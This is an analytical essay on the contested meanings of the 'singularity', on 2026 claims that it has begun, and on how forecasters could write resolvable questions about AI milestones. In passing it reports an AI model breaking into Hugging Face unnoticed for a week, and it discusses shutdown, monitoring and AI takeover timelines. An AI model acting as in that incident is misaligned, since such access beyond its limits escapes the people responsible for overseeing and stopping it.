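The Collison brothers have the most ordinary evidence. In 2026 the number of companies formed through Stripe's incorporation service more than doubled, and new sign-ups rose by 50%. The median new customer earned 50% more than the previous year's customers had at the same stage. Kahn adds an analysis of census data showing that the number of one-person firms has risen by 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger firms has stayed roughly flat. This evidence points towards a definition based on growth, but a jump in the number of small firms using one payment company falls far short of an economy whose growth rate keeps rising. The brothers themselves called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked".

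Schmidt did not use the word "singularity" in the lines quoted on X. He said that recursive self-improvement (RSI) was producing gains in intelligence at a rate "so shocking, I can't keep up with it". His claim fits the process definition, but his difficulty keeping up is weak evidence for it, since a person can also fall behind when progress is fast but steady. According to *2027*, by The Random Archivist, two other Google figures had also talked about the mechanism and not the singularity. On 14 October Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", and two weeks later Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up the training of Google's models.

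Bauschard (2026) made the longest argument for the claim in a newsletter post, *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*. He says that AI now produces new knowledge, that people use some of it to build better AI, and that this loop is "what the word Singularity was always about". His evidence is mostly mathematics from the autumn, including a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and he acknowledges that several of the results had not yet been independently checked.

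One of his examples, a proof about matrix multiplication, does bear on the loop, because AI systems spend most of their computing power multiplying matrices. The proof, since written up by independent mathematicians, shows that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows no faster than about n^2.25, down from the previous record of about n^2.37. But results of this kind describe what happens as n grows without limit, and the methods behind earlier records were too cumbersome to use at practical sizes. The proof is new knowledge, but it won't be part of the loop until a developer uses it to train a model faster.

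Four news reports on Altman's remark supplied the missing definitions themselves, and each defined the singularity differently. They described it as the point at which AI surpasses humans (Quiroz-Gutierrez), gets better than humans at "generating results" (The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible*), improves itself faster than people can keep up with (The Week), or advances in ways people can't predict (Live Science).

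### What the critics were denying

Asked whether the singularity had arrived, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said no and added that Altman doesn't believe it has either, according to TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026). His evidence was that Altman had recently said AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. That is a good argument against the claim that machines have taken over AI research, but not against the larval version in Altman's essay, which requires much less. Russell and Altman may well agree about what AI systems are doing at OpenAI and differ only over what to call it.

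Yampolskiy replied that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." He told Popular Science that the whole point is progress so quick that "you can't keep up", but in the same sentence he made it a condition that machines take over science and engineering. On that view, the time between new models could shrink indefinitely without a singularity, as long as people were doing most of the work. Shivam cites figures in which the time between Anthropic's frontier models fell from 444 days to about 60, and notes that version numbers are partly a marketing decision.

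Bostrom also used the process definition. He saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems don't learn continually from their work. According to The Week, he told Business Insider that using one is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". This is a real limitation, but Good's loop may not need continual learning, since a machine that retained nothing from one day to the next could still write the training code for a better machine.

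Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, objected that AI systems "do not want anything" and that their purposes come from the people who set their objectives. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group expected a singularity to include AI "setting its own goals and intents" and sustaining itself. Good's argument doesn't require machines to have their own goals or sustain themselves. His ultraintelligent machine could be docile and still set off an intelligence explosion by designing better machines whenever people asked. Vinge did think superhuman machines would refuse to be tools, but he saw this as a consequence of the singularity. Agrawal and Jackson therefore added a condition that Good and Vinge did not set, and Altman could accept their points about goals and keep his view.

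Only James Barrat, an author who has long warned about the dangers of AI, told Business Insider that he agreed with Altman. He cited the attack on Hugging Face as a sign that AI had "slipped from our control". But Altman called the singularity "hugely positive, awesome for the world", and he would hardly describe a loss of control that way, so he and Barrat mean different things by the term.

The attack is a borderline case even on Barrat's definition. Jackson pointed out that OpenAI could still shut the models down, while TechCentral noted that nobody had intervened because nobody knew about it for a week. The ability to shut models down is of little use when nobody knows it is needed, but better monitoring could correct that failure.

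Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that people hyping the singularity deliberately confuse it with AGI and with uploading human minds to computers, which he calls "total gibberish right now". He is right that these are separate ideas, but the confusion may not be deliberate, since Kurzweil's bestseller made the merger of people and machines one of the term's established meanings. Crowcroft also conceded that AI is slowly starting to do most of the work of improving AI, but he doesn't think this is new, because people have always used tools to make better tools, and programmers have long used compilers to write better compilers. Compilers have never set off an explosion, so a loop of this kind can run for decades without accelerating by itself, though other such loops might still accelerate.

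The most thorough reply was the one by Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complained that none of the executives had defined the term, and then went through several definitions himself:

- People have not merged with AI through brain implants.
- They can still switch AI systems off.
- They can still see some way into the future.
- AI has not brought an age of abundance.
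- AI is nowhere near surpassing the best people at everything. By his count, current systems can do at most two of ten demanding tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet, among them writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar.

This is a better method than choosing one definition as the real one, and most of his verdicts are correct. But his list omits the question of whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. The definition based on that speedup has the most evidence behind it, and Altman's essay relies on it. Marcus quotes Good's passage about machines designing better machines, but treats it only as a threshold, a step beyond AGI. He also cites companies that laid staff off because of AI and then quietly rehired people. That is a fair criticism of corporate hype, but no definition of the singularity includes a prediction about a company's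 headcount in a given year.

The definition matters even when the speakers agree. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, and Shivam counts this as one of four declarations, along with those of Hassabis, Altman and Musk. Huang has also dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week. These statements are consistent because an AI system can match people without improving itself or transforming anything.

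### Whether the term has a precise meaning

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter took the opposite view from Marcus, writing in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) that the term "has a precise meaning." They credit Vinge with defining it in 1993 as the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins improving itself, so that people can no longer predict or control the acceleration. They therefore require that the system improve itself repeatedly and that it be more intelligent than people.

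Vinge's text doesn't support Riemer and Peter's account. Two of his four routes to superhuman intelligence, biological enhancement and close links between people and computers, don't require a machine that exceeds human intelligence on its own or improves itself. Vinge did expect superhuman minds to create still greater ones, but he defined the singularity as the point where old models must be discarded, which is far from precise. Riemer and Peter describe Good's intelligence explosion and add Vinge's unpredictability at the end.

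Their own argument also undermines the definition. They say that asking whether people or machines are more intelligent "does not compute", because there is no single scale for ranking both. If so, nobody could establish that machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and half of the precise meaning cannot be tested.

Riemer and Peter also object that a model's internal numbers are fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face was identical afterwards. This is true of that model, but it counts against a definition in which the machine must change itself, and few people hold that definition. Good's machine only has to design a better machine. They recognise that models help to generate training data and write code for later systems, but reply that people still start each round. This is their best point, because it identifies something that would have to change for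 a singularity to happen.

Shivam also writes that the word has "a very specific, very old meaning", but then gives two meanings, Good's self-improving machine and Vinge's unpredictable future. Yudkowsky had put these in separate schools of thought nineteen years earlier.

### Vague, ambiguous or contested

A word can be unclear in at least three ways. It can be vague, like "tall", which has one meaning but no exact height at which it starts to apply. It can be ambiguous, like "bank", which can mean the side of a river or a place that lends money. It can also be contested, like "fair" in arguments about taxes, where people share a rough idea of fairness but disagree about what it requires.

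One way to check whether two people disagree about more than the word "singularity" is to restate their claims without it. Altman then says that AI has started to help improve AI, and Agrawal says that AI systems have no wishes of their own. These claims don't conflict, so the two were using the word in different senses. The same is true of Musk, who thinks AI is superhuman in many fields, and Riemer and Peter, who say that AI "vastly exceeds us at some tasks".

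TechCentral found two experts who would still disagree if they dropped the word "singularity". Steven Boykey Sidley, a partner at an investment firm, and Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, both use self-improvement as the test. Sidley thinks the singularity has started, because Claude will design the next Claude with people only "at the edges". Rosman rejects that conclusion. They disagree about how much of the work AI does and about how much is enough. The second disagreement arises because the test is vague. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, but the test sets no threshold, which could be 25%, 50% or 100%.

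Some of the dispute is about a shared idea. Bostrom, Russell, Rosman, and Riemer and Peter all have something like Good's loop in mind, but they argue about whether it requires continual learning, research without people, or a machine that starts each round itself. This is worth arguing about because the answer affects what to watch for.

So the term is mainly ambiguous, most of its meanings are vague, and one of them is also contested. Speakers can remove the ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend. To remove the vagueness, someone has to choose a boundary, and any choice will be partly arbitrary. The contested meaning needs an argument about which version is most worth tracking.

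Narrower terms already support better arguments. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises a debate in which the two sides argue about the same things, such as diminishing returns and how much of AI research can be automated. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, describes a conversation in which Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil estimate the chance of the same event, an intelligence explosion that produces AI systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

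The definitions arguably still share a core. In nearly all of them, unaided human minds no longer limit what happens. People no longer design the machines, the number of human workers no longer limits the economy, and forecasters can no longer assume that minds like their own will make the future. Thorstad, who doubts that any of this will happen, describes the singularity as a "fundamental discontinuity in human history", after which people's fate depends largely on how they interact with artificial agents. The arrival of superhuman intelligence could cause all these changes, so they could reasonably count as one event. Doctors similarly treat a fever, a rash and a cough as one disease when a single virus causes them, even though each symptom can occur without the others.

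The case that the definitions name one event is weaker for some than for others. Ulam's sentence doesn't mention superhuman minds. In Kurzweil's version, people merge with the machines and so remain in charge of events, which fits poorly with a core about people losing control. We could widen the core to any change after which life can't continue as before. That would include Ulam and Kurzweil, but also farming and the Industrial Revolution. Eden's group ran into this problem when it asked whether the singularity was unique or there had been others.

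The comparison with a disease also depends on the symptoms appearing together, and so far they haven't. Unpredictable and opaque systems have existed for decades, AI has only recently begun to speed up its own development, and the data from Stripe don't show an economic explosion. A common cause is still possible, because superintelligence has not arrived and its effects can't have started. If it does arrive, and growth, forecasting and human understanding all change within a few years, those who spoke of a single event will have guessed correctly before anyone could check.

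## Whether forecasters can use the term

Forecasters often use the clairvoyance test to check whether a question is clear enough for people to judge later who forecast well. A question passes if someone who knew everything that will ever happen could answer it without asking what it means. "Will the United Nations' estimate of world population for 1 July 2037 exceed 9 billion?" passes, but "Will the singularity happen by 2045?" doesn't, because the clairvoyant would have to ask whether "singularity" meant infinite growth, self-improving machines, a breakdown in forecasting or something else.

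### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's dates

Vinge at least put dates on his forecast, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Noahpinion repeats those dates as a forecast of the singularity, which changes what would make it wrong. If greater-than-human intelligence appeared in December 2030 but ordinary life continued until the singularity in 2032, Vinge's forecast would be right and Noahpinion's version would be wrong.

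Even a clairvoyant might not be able to tell whether Vinge's forecast had come true. Two of his four routes require computers or networks to "wake up", and knowing every future event might not reveal whether a machine was conscious. The other two need a rule for how much cleverer than anyone alive today an enhanced person must be. Vinge also gave no probability. If "surprised" means that he was 90% sure, he should expect to be wrong one time in ten, so the lack of a singularity by the end of 2030 would not show that his reasoning was bad. The forecast would clearly have failed, though, if the best people could still beat every machine, network and enhanced person at most intellectual work on 1 January 2031.

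In the same essay Vinge wrote that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That deadline passed in 2023, and nobody can say whether he was right. If someone builds a superintelligence in 2028, researchers may find that the chips of 2023 could have run it.

Kurzweil's 2029 date is much easier for forecasters to use because he bet money on it. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made a bet through the Long Now Foundation on whether a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Three judges each hold two-hour typed conversations with the computer and with three people. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it at least as human as two of the three people. If no computer has done this when the bet ends, Kurzweil loses.

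A clairvoyant could easily settle that bet, but the Turing test measures something narrow. Seth told Live Science that it is "a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence", and Kurzweil himself treats passing it as an early stage on the way to the singularity.

Kurzweil's 2045 date has no such rule. The forecast would clearly fail if 2045 ended and nobody had an artificial extension of the neocortex, but it's hard to see how it could clearly succeed. Suppose a tenth of the population had one, and their doctors disagreed about whether it had made them a thousand or a million times more intelligent. Kurzweil could claim a hit and his critics a miss, and no further facts would decide between them.

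### The move to narrower terms

In January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The immediate reason was commercial, though the change looks like a judgment on the word "singularity". The institute had just sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a training company that Kurzweil co-founded, and had agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organizations.

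Bostrom rejected the word "singularity" on its merits. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he wrote that people had "used [it] confusedly in many disparate senses", and that it had taken on almost religious connotations of technological utopia. He thought most of those meanings were irrelevant to his argument, so he wrote about superintelligence and the intelligence explosion instead. The LessWrong entry on the singularity likewise calls it a term "with a number of different meanings" and refers readers to separate entries for the intelligence explosion, the event horizon thesis, and hard and soft takeoff.

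"Takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. Bostrom called it fast if it took minutes, hours or days, and slow if it took decades or centuries. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition that economists could check, in which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so in a slow takeoff people would see extraordinary growth in the statistics well before the fastest phase. Christiano's definition passes the clairvoyance test, apart from arguments about how to measure output.

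"Transformative AI", a term the grantmaker Open Philanthropy adopted in 2016, means AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It is the closest of the newer terms to Ulam's sentence, since it specifies effects and leaves open what the machines can do. But historians still argue about when the Industrial Revolution began, so someone judging a forecast of transformative AI could easily misdate its arrival by decades.

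The narrowest of these terms is "automated coder", from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human engineers than stop using AI to write code. The definition is clever because it depends on what a company would choose to keep, which avoids arguments about intelligence. Strictly, though, it fails the clairvoyance test, because no company will ever face that choice and a judge would have to guess what the company would have done.

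AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) summarizes the same term as "full automation of coding", which is a stricter standard, because a company whose AI did 80% of the coding might already prefer losing its engineers to losing the AI. The meaning of a term can vary this much between two summaries even when specialists invented it for forecasting and have used it for only a year or so.

### How much the wording matters

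The best evidence on how wording affects forecasts comes from a series of surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants. Some estimated when unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Others estimated when all human occupations would become fully automatable, and their forecast reached 50% in 2116.

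These answers are inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that outperformed people at every task could do every job. Full automation should therefore be possible by the time such machines exist, but the researchers put it 69 years later. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would do.

One possible reason is that the researchers who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and may have had the hardest ones in mind. The disagreement is also much smaller for early dates. Respondents gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027, and gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037. That ten-year gap grows to many decades for the dates by which they thought each outcome more likely than not.

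The same name can also cover different events. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes an early survey, from 2012 and 2013, about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave it an even chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050. Later surveys use the same phrase for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the date in the newest one is 2042. The later group expects something much harder by about the same time, so comparing only the dates would hide how much expert forecasts changed in a decade.

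For this reason, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns against comparing its results with those of a 2019 survey by other researchers, who had reworded the definition. AI Impacts has kept its own wording nearly identical from round to round (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), so its trend is more informative than any single date. However respondents interpreted the two questions, both groups' forecasts moved closer between the 2022 and 2024 rounds, by 17 years for the every-task date and 66 years for the every-occupation date.

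### The latest forecasts

AI Impacts published the newest round of its survey in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers had answered more than 18 months earlier, in December 2024. About 10% of those invited replied, which left 1,580 usable answers. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because the survey drew its names from conferences and a journal where those companies now publish less. The every-occupation date was 2098, still 56 years after the every-task date, and the organisers say they don't know why the difference is so large.

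Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much more detailed definition of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. One stubborn occupation would be enough to delay AGI under this definition. (A footnote to the same article describes the bar differently, as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks.)

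The institute's question resolves when more than half of its panel agrees that such a system exists, so the forecast is partly about when experts will agree. The median answer was 2050, assuming it happens before 2100, and the median chance of that was 80%. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance by 2050. The panel's conditional chance rises to 75% by 2065, so the overall chance would pass 50% only in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough, since medians of separate answers don't combine exactly, but it suggests that headlines such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" give a date several years too early.

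Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two well-known AGI questions. To count as "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, score at least 90% on a set of language puzzles, reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. To count as the "first general AI system", a system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, do very well on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions.

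| What has to happen | Who is forecasting | 50% date | When they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system passes the four "weakly general" tests | Metaculus users | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| One system passes the harder tests, including the model car | Metaculus users | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers | 2042 | December 2024 |
| A panel agrees that AGI exists, if it ever does before 2100 | Superforecasters | 2047 | April–May 2026 |
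| The same | AI experts | 2050 | April–May 2026 |
| All occupations are fully automatable | AI researchers | 2098 | December 2024 |

(Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.)

Most of these milestones could loosely be called AGI, and their dates run from 2028 to 2098. The forecasts also come from different people and different months, so wording doesn't explain the whole spread. But the two Metaculus dates come from the same site in the same month and are still four years apart, probably in part because one question requires a robot that can build a model car. Precise criteria also have drawbacks. The Loebner Prize last took place in 2019, so the first question could stay open because nobody organises a suitable test.

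The AI Futures Project expects its milestones far sooner. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, and the summer update then moved the project's dates slightly earlier. FutureSearch reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland likewise moved their personal AGI forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. The project's November update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites, is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

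In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says he disagrees with the project about this. The project's median for that milestone is therefore presumably 2027 or earlier. Zvi also warns that people who compare "timelines" are often "talking about different things". His round-up is an example, since it sets the project's forecast beside Christiano's view that AI systems could potentially take over within six to twelve months, and AI could automate all AI research without taking over.

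Narrow questions also show forecasters how accurate they are sooner than a question about the singularity could. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task the best AI model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model with a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the increase that the median expert had predicted by the end of the year had happened in under three weeks.

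### Adding up thousands of predictions

Live Science puts the chance of human-level AGI "within a few decades" at roughly 50%, citing a 2025 study that analysed more than 8,000 predictions by experts, entrepreneurs and scientists. A sample that large reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for people predicting different things.

Suppose 2,000 people all expect the weakly general system in 2028, the general one in 2032, machines that beat people at every task in 2042, and full automation in 2098. If each person publishes a date for one milestone, and 500 people choose each milestone, the median of the pooled dates is 2037, a year in which none of them expects a milestone. If the first milestone then becomes fashionable and 1,200 people choose it, the median falls to 2028, nine years earlier, even though nobody has changed their mind.

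Large collections also tend to mix old predictions with new ones, and to count the same person several times if they publish often. "A few decades" is so broad that almost every date in the table above would fit.

FutureSearch has a smaller version of the same problem and is more open about it. Its tracker of individual forecasters applies one definition to all of them, that AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, and FutureSearch admits that for some this is "a bit of a stretch". The mismatch matters less here because the tracker follows the same people over time. If a forecaster keeps to one private definition, a three-year shift in their date is still a real change of mind, even if the date can't be compared with anyone else's.

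### Four questions that someone could settle

Forecasters could still ask about the singularity by writing a separate question for each definition. The numbers in the drafts below are arbitrary, but each draft is specific enough that someone who could see the future could give a definite answer.

For explosive growth:

> *Before 2046, will world output after inflation, according to the World Bank, grow by at least 30% in one calendar year and by a higher percentage in the next, counting only growth above the previous peak?*

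The last clause keeps a recovery from counting, because an economy that shrank by 30% in a war would have to grow by 43% just to return to its earlier size. The draft leaves out infinite growth, which no statistical office could report. It also misses benefits that cost very little. If AI systems found cheap cures for most cancers, life would change enormously, but measured output might hardly move.

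For self-improvement that sustains itself:

> *Before 2036, will independent auditors find that the computing power one developer needs to train a model to a fixed standard has halved four times in succession, each time at least 5% faster than the time before, while the developer's research staff and research computing grew by less than 5% in total?*

The first 5% threshold is a compromise. At the central estimate of r for AI software (1.2), each halving would take only about 7% less time than the last, so a threshold above that would miss a loop of that strength. But even at 5%, auditors would have to detect differences that are probably smaller than their measurement error.

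The condition on staff and computing is even more awkward because developers keep buying chips. The answer could be "no" for years even if the loop would have sustained itself without the new chips. Auditors could try to correct for them, but estimates of Anthropic's acceleration already vary widely with the method used. The draft also doesn't cover whether the resulting models are any good at work outside AI research.

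For a shrinking prediction horizon:

> *Every January from 2027, a panel will answer 200 yes-or-no questions, from the same templates each year, about events one to ten years ahead. Before 2060, will the longest lead time at which the panel beats historical base rates fall by half within ten years?*

The drawback is that the longest forecasts take ten years to score. A major war or pandemic could also shorten the horizon for a while. Fixed templates cover things people already know to ask about, such as prices, populations and elections, but Vinge worried most about developments that nobody would have thought of.

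Loss of understanding needs the longest rule:

> *Each year, auditors will draw at random 200 AI decisions that affected someone's liberty, medical treatment or more than $1 million. Three leading experts will get the system's full records, any tools except the system itself, and five working days to explain each decision. A second team will read only the explanation and predict what the system would decide in 20 altered versions of the case. Before 2041, will the second team get fewer than 18 right for more than half of the decisions, two years running, and fail at least 20 percentage points more often than it does with comparable decisions by people?*

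Without the second team, experts might train a copycat program that predicted the system's decisions but explained nothing. If the decision changes in about half of the altered cases, someone guessing by coin toss would get 18 or more right about once in 5,000 attempts. The comparison with people answers the objection that human decisions are unexplainable too, because it tests whether AI decisions are clearly harder to explain.

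A test like this would be expensive but not absurd. Each annual round, with 200 AI decisions and 200 human ones, would take the first team alone 6,000 working days, or about 27 person-years of expert time. The sampling error on the AI failure rate would be about seven percentage points either way.

It would measure decisions that experts can't explain in a week, not decisions that nobody could ever understand. It ignores whether people can check or stop a decision, and a random sample could easily miss the most important one. Companies might refuse to hand over full records, and the rule would need to cover that case.

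The answer may already be "yes". The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions still missed more than half of its moves afterwards, though they had no written explanations and the result may not carry over to loans or diagnoses. Because experts may already be failing, anyone running this test would have to treat the first year as a baseline. If experts failed on 70% of AI decisions in 2027, only a change from that level could count as an event.

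### The case for a loose word

A loose idea can direct attention decades before anyone can test it. By the clairvoyance standard, Good should not have made his argument in 1965, because he had no index of AI research, no definition of intelligence that a judge could apply and no way to measure whether machines were speeding up their own design. But later researchers learned from it what to look for, and METR's auditors went into Anthropic to measure something close to the loop he described. If people had waited for resolution criteria before discussing the idea, they would have started much later.

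The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran the forecasting tournaments in which superforecasters made their name, has long worried about the opposite danger. In a class that Edge (2015) published, he said that tournament questions must be rigorously resolvable, "which means they have to be micro", while the debates that matter are about big things. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose a way to connect the two. Forecasters build a tree that starts with small questions and ends with the large outcome they care about, then check whether the small questions would change anyone's mind. Their measure is

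Evidence ratio = |average forecast if A happens − average forecast if A doesn't| / average spread among forecasters

(leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero).

In the paper's invented example, forecasters give a 45% chance of world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 if AI does well on a programming test by 2030, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The gap between those forecasts is 35 points, so if the typical spread among forecasters is 10 points, the ratio of gap to spread is 3.5. For a question about whether the Red Sox will win the World Series, the ratio is zero, because forecasters put the chance of such growth at 15% whether or not the team wins. Forecasters can sensibly use a vague worry about the singularity to decide where to add questions to the tree, but the final question on the branch is about growth above 15% and doesn't use the word "singularity".

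Karger and colleagues suggest that skilled forecasters facing a question that can't be settled predict what another skilled team will say, which gives them feedback within days. The researchers acknowledge that two teams can agree because they share a mistake. Teams forecasting the "singularity" could also agree on a number while using the word for different events.

A vague question can still be informative if its wording stays the same. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel to place AI on a scale of technologies, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Vinge opened his 1993 essay by comparing the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth, so level 10 is about as close as a current survey gets to asking about his singularity. Experts on average give level 10 an 11% chance by 2040,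 and superforecasters give it 8.5%. The boundary between levels 9 and 10 is inexact, but among superforecasters who answered twice, the average expected level rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, which is evidence that their opinions changed.

Defenders of the word can also point out that its replacements are disputed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones outside its training, at least as well as a well-trained person. Under that definition, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. In the same poll, 26.2% said AI was already capable of recursive self-improvement. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, complains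 that people use "recursive self-improvement" for everything from AI that makes human researchers more productive to AI that improves itself with no help.

The meaning of AGI is also disputed, but those disputes are easier to resolve. They are mostly about how capable a system must be to count as AGI, which a sentence or two can specify, as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition shows. People who disagree about the singularity first have to choose whether to define it by growth, design, forecasting or comprehension, and no adjustment to one of those definitions turns it into another.

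A precise measure can also draw forecasters' attention to the wrong thing. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) argues that forecasts based on METR's measurements greatly overestimate what AI does in real work. He reports that, within OpenAI, the length of research task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. If he is right, some forecasters have carefully predicted benchmark performance while misjudging AI's effects in the world. That would be a reason to choose better measures rather than return to the term "singularity", which doesn't specify anything to measure.

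Seth thinks people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight, as historians did with the Industrial Revolution. Forecasters could still turn this into a question, such as "In 2060, will most members of a panel of historians agree that a singularity took place before 2046?" The question passes the clairvoyance test, since the clairvoyant only needs to read the vote. But forecasters would then be predicting how historians talk in 2060, and the panel could confirm Kurzweil's date because the word "singularity" was still popular.
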